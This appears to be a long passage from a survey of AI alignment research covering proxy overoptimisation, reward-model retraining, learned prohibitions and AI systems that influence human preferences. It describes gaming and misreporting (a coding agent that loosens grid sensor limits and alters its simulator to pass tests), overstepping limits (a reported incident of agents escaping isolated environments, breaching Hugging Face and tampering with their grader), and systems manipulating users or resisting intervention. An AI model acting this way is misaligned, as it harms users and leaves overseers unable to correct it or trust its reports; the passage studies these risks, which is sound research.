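In all these proposals, people or institutions revise the norms, and the system's task is to follow them. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a 2022 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, considers agents whose own aims change fundamentally during their lifetime. It argues that artificial general intelligence has a substantial probability of being such an agent. Designers would then have to create a "meta-function" that guides the agent's developing aims to an equilibrium where its behaviour fits human values. They could not align it by choosing the right aims before it starts to act.

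In a simple model of this process, the clinic's assistant gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to a patient's earlier wishes when they conflict with her present ones. Each month, the meta-function moves w halfway towards the value that people recommend in their feedback. If they always recommend 0.8, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725, while one that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825. Both approach 0.8, so the designers didn't need to get the starting value right.

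But feedback may depend on what the assistant does. Suppose families who dislike its approach leave the clinic. An assistant with w below 0.5 then gets feedback mainly from people who recommend 0.2, and one with w above 0.5 gets it mainly from people who recommend 0.8. The starting value therefore determines where w settles. If w starts at 0.4, it settles near 0.2, and if it starts at 0.6, it settles near 0.8. Both values are stable, and in each case most of the families who stay approve of the result, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't show that the assistant's aims are acceptable.

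In this model, neither the meta-function nor the assistant's concepts ever change. The assistant can change how much an earlier wish counts, but not its concept of a wish. Spizzirri's open specification would allow both the meta-function and the concepts to change. He connects the specification to the "normative domain", by which he means people's continuing practice of moral reasoning and criticism, so his proposal doesn't depend on moral realism.

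Spizzirri asks this only of autonomous systems, so suppose the clinic's assistant manages the care of thousands of patients for years with little supervision. His four requirements would then apply as follows:

- Interaction with moral agents: it deals continually with patients, relatives and nurses who praise, blame and question it. Spizzirri thinks one supervisor would be too few, just as one person's ratings would be a poor basis for training.
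- Real consequences: it learns what happened to people after it held to an old wish or set one aside, and simulated patients are not a substitute.
- Moral discussion that can change minds: it takes part in the staff's arguments about such cases, and the conclusions remain open to revision.
- Revision of concepts: it can come to distinguish a patient's approval at one moment from a commitment she made about her future, although its training treated both simply as "consent".

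The assistant would then handle the dementia patient's request without waiting for a new rule. Spizzirri gives four signs that such a system is working. It should keep responding to moral reasons in unfamiliar circumstances, resolve conflicts case by case without a fixed ranking of values, revise its concepts in detectable ways when new moral categories arise, and resist both manipulation and drift towards whatever suits its other goals. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to look for these signs in a model's internal workings, but says current methods cannot do this in the most advanced models.

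### Bad rules and bad values

| Proposal | Who takes part | What changes | What prompts the change | What counts as going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete contract | Designers, and the courts and communities whose norms fill the gaps | Implied terms | A situation the written terms omit, or a change in law or custom | Reading the terms literally, or supplying one that people would not recognise |
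| Fair process | The people the system affects | Principles | Objections, or newly affected people | Conduct that breaks the principles, or that nobody has justified to those affected |
| Role norms | Those with a stake in each use | Norms for the role | New uses and evolving norms | Serving a user at unreasonable cost to others, or manipulating the user |
| Appropriateness | Users, communities, developers and regulators | Local norms, and the system's grasp of them | Approval and disapproval | Conduct that does not fit the setting |
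| Developing aims | The agent, and the designers of its meta-function | The agent's aims | The agent's experience | Aims that settle where behaviour conflicts with human values |
| Open specification | The system and the people it deals with | Values and the concepts behind them | Continuing interaction | Manipulation, or drift towards the system's other goals |

In the first three rows, people can usually find a mistake in a text or a recognised norm. Suppose the clinic adopts a rule that a recorded wish always prevails, and a frightened patient who begs to leave her home has to stay there. The staff can read the rule, see that it caused the harm and repeal it. Such revision has familiar dangers. The hospital's lawyers may have more influence on the rule than patients do, the revision may take a year, and the system may satisfy the new wording while defeating the rule's purpose.

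A mistake in developed values may not appear in any document. Suppose the assistant gradually starts treating confused patients' requests as mere symptoms, because its work goes more smoothly when it ignores them. It still says that it respects consent, and staff assume the word means what it used to. The developers could restore an earlier copy, but they would first have to notice the change, and they would lose anything the assistant had correctly learned since. Appropriateness lies between these cases. Communities can change a norm openly, but the system's understanding of it comes from continual learning that perhaps nobody has checked.

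Spizzirri acknowledges that developing values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to predict or detect. He still prefers these risks, arguing that people can study and correct a developmental process as it happens. He compares this to children's moral development, which psychologists can follow so that adults can intervene when it goes wrong. The comparison is less reassuring for artificial systems. Psychologists know what healthy development looks like because they have studied many children, and adults are usually more capable than the children they correct. The first artificial system of this kind would have no such comparison group, and the proposal is meant for systems whose abilities outgrow any fixed set of rules.

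## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised, fixed or revised

A system that acts while people are still working out its values needs some target in the meantime, and that target will probably leave out things they care about. Researchers have used mathematical models and experiments to study what happens when a system pursues such a target, and how much it helps if people can change the target.

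Much of this work starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. If a feed shows posts in chronological order, people mostly click on what interests them, so clicks are a fair measure of interest. If the feed instead selects the posts with the most predicted clicks, it will also pick up misleading headlines, which attract clicks without interesting anyone. Pursuing clicks can also take attention and screen space away from things that clicks don't measure. Modest optimisation of a proxy often helps, but overoptimisation begins when further gains on the proxy stop serving the principal.

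### A recommender with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models competition for limited resources. The state of the world consists of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The system then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

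Their example is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't give a starting point or a floor. Suppose that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement quality rise together. Arithmetic on their set-up then gives this path:

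| A, revenue | B, engagement quality | C, diversity | D, well-being | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility climbs from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, below its starting level. A manager who watched only the proxy would see nothing unusual when utility began to fall. The last stretch is the most wasteful, since raising revenue and engagement quality from 7 to 7.07 lowers diversity and well-being by one point each.

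Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't solve the problem, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations every possible pair eventually left utility lower than at the start. They also prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use what this frees up to raise the proxy.

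### When the loss has no limit

A floor of zero limits the damage in this example. Theorem 2 of the paper gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. The main one is that, for any level of utility u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning here that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has a utility below u.

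If this condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large. If the condition fails, a system can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without keeping utility down.

A smaller example shows why the condition matters. Suppose utility is revenue plus well-being, revenue cannot be negative, and the constraint is

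revenue² + well-being ≤ 100

Each extra unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the last. A revenue of 10 uses 100 units, and a revenue of 20 uses 400. A system that maximises revenue lowers well-being to its floor to free up budget for more revenue. If the floor is 0, revenue reaches 10 and utility is 10. If the floor is −300, revenue reaches 20 and utility is −280. If the floor is −800, revenue reaches 30 and utility is −770. But if the constraint were revenue + well-being ≤ 100, each extra unit of revenue would lower well-being by one unit, and utility would stay at 100 however far well-being fell.

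Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture the difference with what they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, U is utility and C is the function that defines the constraint. Sensitivity is the extra utility from spending a little more of the shared budget on that attribute. In the feed it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources to the proxy attributes raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) every sensitivity is 0.1, so shifting more resources no longer raises utility. The paper shows that, under some technical assumptions, the theorem's main condition holds whenever sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes grow.

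Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the assumption is reasonable. However, the theorem is about the limit and doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. A company that replaces its feed every six months may never see the decline. The floor also matters, because a user who dislikes a feed can leave, which limits the harm to that person, but someone who depends on a power grid has no such protection.

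### Proxies that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) discusses a criticism by Neth (2026), who found the four-attribute model insightful but too narrow. A designer might include every attribute people care about in the objective and still simplify how those attributes trade off. The paper therefore studies proxies that rise with every attribute but weigh the attributes differently than people do.

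For example, suppose the feed's proxy is 7A + 7B + C + D, which includes all four attributes but counts revenue and engagement quality seven times as much as the others. The proxy is highest at (7, 7, 1, 1), where true utility is 16, no better than at the start. Cross and colleagues prove that the worst result of optimising a proxy that includes every attribute is the least valuable state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. With a floor of zero, the worst frontier states in the feed have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a utility of 10. Including every attribute therefore protects against a state in which all of them could be higher, but a feed that shows only advertisements may still lie on the frontier.

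They also ask how accurate a proxy must be if designers check it by comparing its scores with people's. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy that agrees about the other three settings but gives the collision a value of 1 is right 75% of the time, and a system that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, and a proxy could make the same error on one while agreeing with people on all the others. If people consider no state perfect, only a test that allows no errors can rule out such a proxy.

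If people consider some states perfect, the test can be looser. Suppose people give the highest possible score to 100 out of 1,000 states. A proxy that leads to the worst state must be wrong about at least 101 states, because it has to score every perfect state too low and the worst state too high. In continuous worlds, by contrast, a proxy that gives a very high score to a tiny region around the worst state can pass any test that tolerates even rare disagreement.

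These theorems prove that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. It would be strange for a system to accidentally learn a score that is right everywhere except at one disaster.

Some serious errors have ordinary causes, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies systems that learn rewards from people's choices. People often choose something unpleasant because of what it leads to, and a system may treat it as something they like for its own sake. The paper's model has three states, which we can think of as ordinary days, packing a suitcase and going on holiday. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0 points, a day of packing −1 and a day of holiday 20, and that on average 98 ordinary days pass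 between a holiday and the next chance to pack. A person who packs and then goes on holiday gets an average of 19 points every 100 days, or 0.19 a day.

Suppose the system has wrongly learned that packing is worth 1. By its score, the normal cycle is worth 0.21 a day and packing every day is worth 1 a day, so it will keep the person packing forever. The true value of this is −1 a day, the worst possible result. The error is only 2 points on a scale that runs up to 20, but it has a large effect because packing, unlike the holiday, can be repeated without a long wait.

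### What revision can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting a person intervene at regular intervals. At each check, the person sees the current state and can stop the system, keep its proxy or replace the proxy. This guarantees nothing in the worst case, because between two checks the system might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. The only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off before it acts, which also yields no gain.

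Better guarantees require the system to be efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes no further than it needs to in order to raise the proxy. The person then builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, values them correctly, and treats the others as constant. Theorem 3 shows that, near the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. By Proposition 4, the person can repeat this step and keep raising true utility as long as the system doesn't move too far between checks. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

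In the feed, people would begin by naming revenue and engagement quality, and stop when all four attributes reach 5, which happens to be the best possible state. If they noticed late, when revenue and engagement quality had risen to 6 and diversity and well-being had fallen to 3.7, the latter two would have the higher sensitivities (0.13 compared with 0.08). A new proxy naming diversity and well-being would lead back towards the best state.

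How much delay they can tolerate depends on how fast the system works. Suppose the feed raises revenue and engagement quality by half a point a month, and a panel stops it at the first meeting where those two no longer have the highest sensitivities.

| The panel meets | The feed stops after | State when it stops | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 8 months | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| Every 3 months | 9 months | (5.5, 5.5, 4.4, 4.4) | 19.9 |
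| Every year | 12 months | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 |

A panel that meets quarterly does nearly as well as one that meets monthly, but if it meets only once a year, the feed has lost all its gains by the time of the meeting. If the feed changed twelve times as fast, even monthly meetings would be too late.

Another safeguard is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, even if no one revises the proxy. But in the feed example, this also prevents any improvement. With diversity and well-being held at 7, revenue can rise only if engagement quality falls by more, so utility stays at 16.

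Combining the two ideas works better. At each check, people name the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system holds the rest constant. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), they might first name revenue and diversity. The system brings each to 5, which raises utility to 18. They then name engagement quality and well-being, and the system brings those to 5 as well, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this method always converges to the best possible state. They caution that nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

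Revising the proxy without that safeguard has demanding requirements of its own:

- People know which attributes matter most at the moment, even if they could never list everything they care about.
- The system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react.
- People remain free to intervene, although a system may have reasons to prevent this, as the dispute about deference in assistance games showed, or to influence what they ask for.

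The person in this model has a complete, unchanging utility function but can't communicate all of it at once. The theorems therefore support revising the proxy, but not Spizzirri's stronger claim that human values have no utility function behind them. A defender of fixed objectives can accept all of the theorems.

### How much information a safe objective needs

If people cannot keep intervening, they have to tell the system enough at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a lower bound on how much they must tell it. They consider a very capable system with an objective that depends only on outcomes. Designers specify this objective before the system learns about its environment.

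To define catastrophe, the researchers compare two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random control program will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. On a scale of value to the designer from −1 to 1, the researchers expect the second robot's results to be close to 0 and the first robot's to be considerably higher. They call a system's performance catastrophic if its average value falls below a safety threshold V between those two values.

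To stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the average value of the results of optimising a random objective, plus half their standard deviation. A capable system that tries to bring about a given outcome will succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might be in. The number p, which measures attainability, is the highest such probability for any outcome.

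Suppose V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. The part in square brackets is then about 2.33 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so designers who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 billion of them. The number is this large mainly because of the attainability factor. Telling the system about one safe outcome helps little if that outcome is almost certainly out of reach, so the designers need to supply something like a list of a billion alternatives.

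Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective is to reduce power cuts while passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The utility company could ban both tricks after discovering them, but it couldn't list every trick in advance.

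The main theorem's bound depends on the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. A system that learned that people dislike one blackout would therefore learn nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. The system can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

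This is the weakest part of the argument. If "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" were a single group, a capable system could almost always bring about some outcome in it. With p close to 1, the bound in the example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3 bits. Real preferences lie somewhere between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where. Both theorems also assume that what people want is statistically independent of what the system can achieve, although people often consider what is possible when deciding what they want.

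Limiting the system's capability reduces the need for information. The researchers prove that, however few bits the designers supply, some proxy will do better than the best uninformed policy if the system optimises it gently enough. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in practice. In their model, a penalty for departing from the uninformed policies keeps the optimisation gentle. The feed that stops at (5, 5, 5, 5) benefits from a poor proxy in the same way. Cross and colleagues also favour limits and mention Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks an action at random from the best few per cent instead of always taking the best one. The drawback is that a limited system may never find the cure its designers hoped for.

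Marklund and colleagues regard online learning of preferences as a promising way to avoid that drawback. A system could receive feedback as people watch it act, ask them about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer what they want from its surroundings. The researchers expect such a system to do better than one with a proxy set in advance, but they prove no theorem about it and leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe. Their argument against fixed objectives also doesn't apply directly to assistance games, where the system keeps learning preferences while it acts.

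### Experiments with retrained reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its scores to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and scored the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score was higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more data.

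For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the large model's score:

score = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the score peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4.

Gao and his co-authors also used the formula to estimate what would happen if developers collected fresh judgements and trained a new reward model several times along the way. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. If k rounds share the total distance equally, the formula becomes

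score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With four rounds, the score in the example peaks at about 5.4 when d is 10.9, and returns to zero when d is 29.6. Both the peak and the distance are four times as large as before. The score still falls eventually, so retraining a limited number of times delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human feedback, and varied how data carried over between rounds, which reward model they optimised against, and where the language model started each round. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated judge's preferences, but the gains became smaller. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far training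 could go. When a round began from a model that had already overoptimised, later rounds often failed to undo the overoptimisation.

Revising the reward model reduced overoptimisation in these experiments but did not remove it. The judges were simulated and their preferences stayed the same, so each new reward model was a better estimate of a fixed target. The results provide little evidence about people who change their minds or judges the system can mislead.

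### Learned trade-offs and prohibitions

New feedback can also be worse than the old. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in supposedly isolated environments. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them. The incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour, but it raises the question of what agents learn from an environment that rewards only completed tasks.

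In the paper's model, an agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, someone may ask an assistant to share a confidential document. Each kind of request has task stakes, such as how urgent it is, and conduct stakes, such as how sensitive the document is. If the designers fix a weight for each, the probability that the assistant shares the document is

1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × task stakes − w₂ × conduct stakes))

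The researchers simulated 144 kinds of request. When the conduct stakes were 2 or more, people never approved of completing the task. The best fixed weights for this environment were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With conduct stakes of 2.5, these weights give a 0.5% chance of sharing the document when the task stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and 99.6% when they are 6. An urgent enough request therefore overrides a rule to which people allow no exceptions.

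The alternative is to learn each trade-off from experience. For each kind of request, the assistant counts how often it has come up, n, and how often people rewarded completing the task, k. It then completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n). If a kind of request has come up 139 times and people never rewarded completing it, the probability is 1/141, or 0.7%, however urgent the next request is. As experience accumulates, the assistant comes to take each action as often as people reward it.

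This matching is questionable as a standard of conduct. In the model, it is best for a population of copies that all face the same uncertainty and survive only if they choose the rewarded action. If people reward the task 80% of the time, a population that always completes it dies out the first time the task isn't rewarded. But a single assistant that matches the frequency is rewarded only 68% of the time, while one that always completes the task is rewarded 80% of the time. Brennan and colleagues add that matching what an environment rewards counts as alignment only if the environment rewards appropriate conduct.

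An assistant that learns from people can also learn from a flawed training environment. Suppose people have shown it 100 times never to share a certain kind of document, and developers then train it in an environment that rewards only completed tasks. The assistant will share the document half the time after 100 lessons in that environment. But if an evaluator checks one decision per lesson, a first violation is more likely than not within 12 lessons. If people had instead given the assistant 1,000 lessons, these figures would be 1,000 and 37. More lessons from people therefore delay the first violation much less than they delay the point at which the assistant shares the document half the time.

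A prohibition can't weaken like this, but experience can't correct it either. Brennan and colleagues compare the two by giving the assistant a starting bias against the task action, equivalent to a number of imaginary past lessons. An infinite bias is a prohibition. The table covers 139 requests of one kind, and its last two columns are for a deployment of 100 copies, under opposite assumptions about what people want.

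| Starting bias, in imaginary lessons | Expected violations if people never approve | Chance of no violation by any copy if people never approve | Chance of survival if people approve 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | Below 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Infinite (a prohibition) | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If a single violation would end the deployment and the designers are sure of the rule, only a prohibition is safe. If they are wrong, the prohibition gives the worst possible result. The last column exaggerates this harm, because in the model a deployment fails the first time people approve of the task and no copy completes it. An operator whose assistant refuses a legitimate request is more likely to complain than to shut it down. The paper shows that when refusing does less harm, a strict rule can be best even if people occasionally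 want an exception, and an agent can follow such a rule until enough evidence builds up against it.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same simulated environment to test whether they would behave like the counting rule. The networks went through 20,000 rounds of human rewards, about 139 for each kind of request, and then 3,000 rounds, about 21 for each kind, that rewarded only completing the task. Some networks learned only from the latest observation, while others kept revisiting their whole history. Among networks trained to predict which action people would reward, those that revisited their history violated the strict rules 12% of the time at the end. Those that learned only from the latest observation violated them more than 97% of the time after only three or four task-only rounds per kind of request.

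The same memory slowed correction when the order was reversed. After 2,000 rounds of rewards for the task alone, the networks that learned only from the latest observation cut violations to below 10% within about 30 rounds of human rewards. The networks that kept their whole history still violated the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds.

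## When the system changes what people want

People can correct a system by revising its objective only if their judgement is independent of the system. A system that talks with them every day, or chooses what they read, can change that judgement. If it then follows their current wishes, as the de dicto reading of alignment requires, it may be serving wishes that it produced.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, and she starts ordering fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but the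 outcome would have horrified her when she made her request. The objective gave the assistant an influence incentive, a reason to change what she wants.

### Rewards that change with the person

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function R. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

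⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T now covers the world and the person together:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to the state s′ and the cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ. In an assistance game, θ also describes what a person wants, but the robot's actions cannot change it.

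Each reward function scores every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice can therefore judge today how the assistant should treat her after she has changed her mind. If no policy is best under all the reward functions she might come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose which reward functions count.

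Suppose a news app shows Maya either serious articles or celebrity gossip each week. At first, she prefers articles. A week of gossip makes her prefer gossip by the following week, and a week of articles restores her original preference.

| | A week of articles | A week of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By Maya's present standards | 1 | −1 |
| By the standards gossip would give her | 0 | 3 |

Ten weeks of articles leave Maya's standards unchanged and are worth 10 points by those standards. Ten weeks of gossip change her standards, and are worth 30 points by the new ones but −10 by the old ones. The articles are better by her old standards and the gossip is better by her new ones, so more information about her tastes wouldn't settle what the app should do. Adding points from before and after the change also assumes that a point means the same to her at both times, which is questionable.

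### Eight answers to whose standards count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, some of which use a baseline in which the system does nothing. Suppose that for Maya, this baseline means she keeps seeing articles.

| Notion of alignment | Standards that judge each week | Ten weeks of articles | Ten weeks of gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maya's standards in that week | 10 | 26 |
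| Final reward | Her standards at the end | 10 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Her standards at the start | 10 | −10 |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards she would have had without the system | 10 | −10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her standards in that week, but the system may not alter their natural course | 10 | Not allowed |
| Myopic reward | Her current standards, looking only at the current week | 1 in the first week | −1 in the first week |
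| Privileged reward | Standards the designer considers correct | 10 or 0 | −10 or 30 |
| ParetoUD | All the standards she could have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Allowed | Not allowed |

Under real-time reward, an app that shows Maya gossip loses a point in the first week, while she still dislikes it, and then earns 3 points in each of the other nine. Changing her earns more than showing her articles if the app plans at least three weeks ahead, since three weeks of gossip earn 5 points and three weeks of articles earn 3. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change, a system that maximises real-time reward has an influence incentive once it plans far enough ahead, provided the average reward after the change can exceed any long-run average available without it.

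Final reward is even more permissive. By the standards Maya holds afterward, a single week of gossip is worth 3 and a week of articles only 1. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already affected them. They liken recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

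Initial reward protects Maya, but it can still lead an assistant to interfere with people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, after which he will hate it. By his initial standards, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. It also doesn't reward the assistant for helping people develop better standards than they would have reached by themselves.

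A myopic system can't plan a slow campaign to change someone, but it also can't plan a course of study whose benefits come later. It may still choose clickbait, which raises engagement today but erodes the user's trust later. A system with a longer planning period could take that lost trust into account, but it could also plan the slow campaign, so neither short nor long planning is safe in general. Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right standards. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category, and the designer then has to defend the choice.

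Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability") are the most cautious. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among those policies, it looks for one that no alternative improves on by some standards without doing worse by others. Each week of gossip is worth −2 points by Maya's present standards, so inaction is the only acceptable policy. If the app instead offered a language course that she rated at 2 a week now and 3 a week after learning to enjoy it, ParetoUD would allow the course, but constrained real-time reward would forbid it because it changes her standards.

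This caution can be excessive. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Her case fits Maya's table if we replace articles with rest and gossip with exercise. Many people would want the app to leave Maya alone but the trainer to nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

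A defender of a fixed objective might treat the person's cognitive state as part of the situation, as with the monthly panel's votes, and write one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once the designer has chosen a notion of alignment, provided that the state includes enough of the past. But the designer still has to choose that notion. The most obvious choice is real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's standards at that moment, and this is the objective that turned Maya into a reader of gossip.

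Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every standard a person could come to hold and how each action would affect the person's standards. Real designers know much less, and it may be unclear what "doing nothing" means for a feed that must show something. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

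### A reason to keep people as they are

A fixed objective doesn't remove the danger. Suppose Maya already likes gossip when the designers learn her standards. An app that scores every week by those standards will show her gossip indefinitely. Even if a friend revives her interest in serious articles, the app will keep showing her gossip until she loses that interest again.

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and they give a more serious example. Developers train a therapy chatbot on the preferences of Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it on new feedback every few months might not help, because Charlie may repeat the preferences that the chatbot has kept in place.

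If people can alter a system or shut it down, the system can also benefit from their agreement with its target. For example, the system trained to promote comfort and freedom from pain would do better by that target if nobody came to value flourishing and asked for something else. It might therefore have reason to steer people away from books or conversations that could change their minds, but only if it could foresee people changing their minds and influence whether they did.

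Following people's current wishes may be less dangerous than preserving those wishes if people keep changing, but there is no guarantee that they will. Once Maya likes gossip, real-time reward gives the app no incentive to let her tire of it. She may end up with the same narrow taste whether a system follows her wishes or preserves them.

### Learning that a system can steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the problem from the learner's side. Their agent learns its reward function while already trying to earn reward, so its actions may affect what it learns. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child can earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor".

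A learning process here is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. In an example with a child and its parents, the same rule can be safe or unsafe depending on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | What asking does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour | It reveals a fact that is the same whichever parent the child asks | Uninfluenceable |
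| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Either parent offers an even chance of "banker", but the choice of parent matters if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks a career by picking a parent | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to learn. As a formula, with h for a complete history and π for a policy, the sum

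Σ P(h | π) × (average reward function after h)

is the same for every π. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable. An uninfluenceable process must meet a stricter condition. What it teaches the agent must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter, so that learning consists of updating on evidence.

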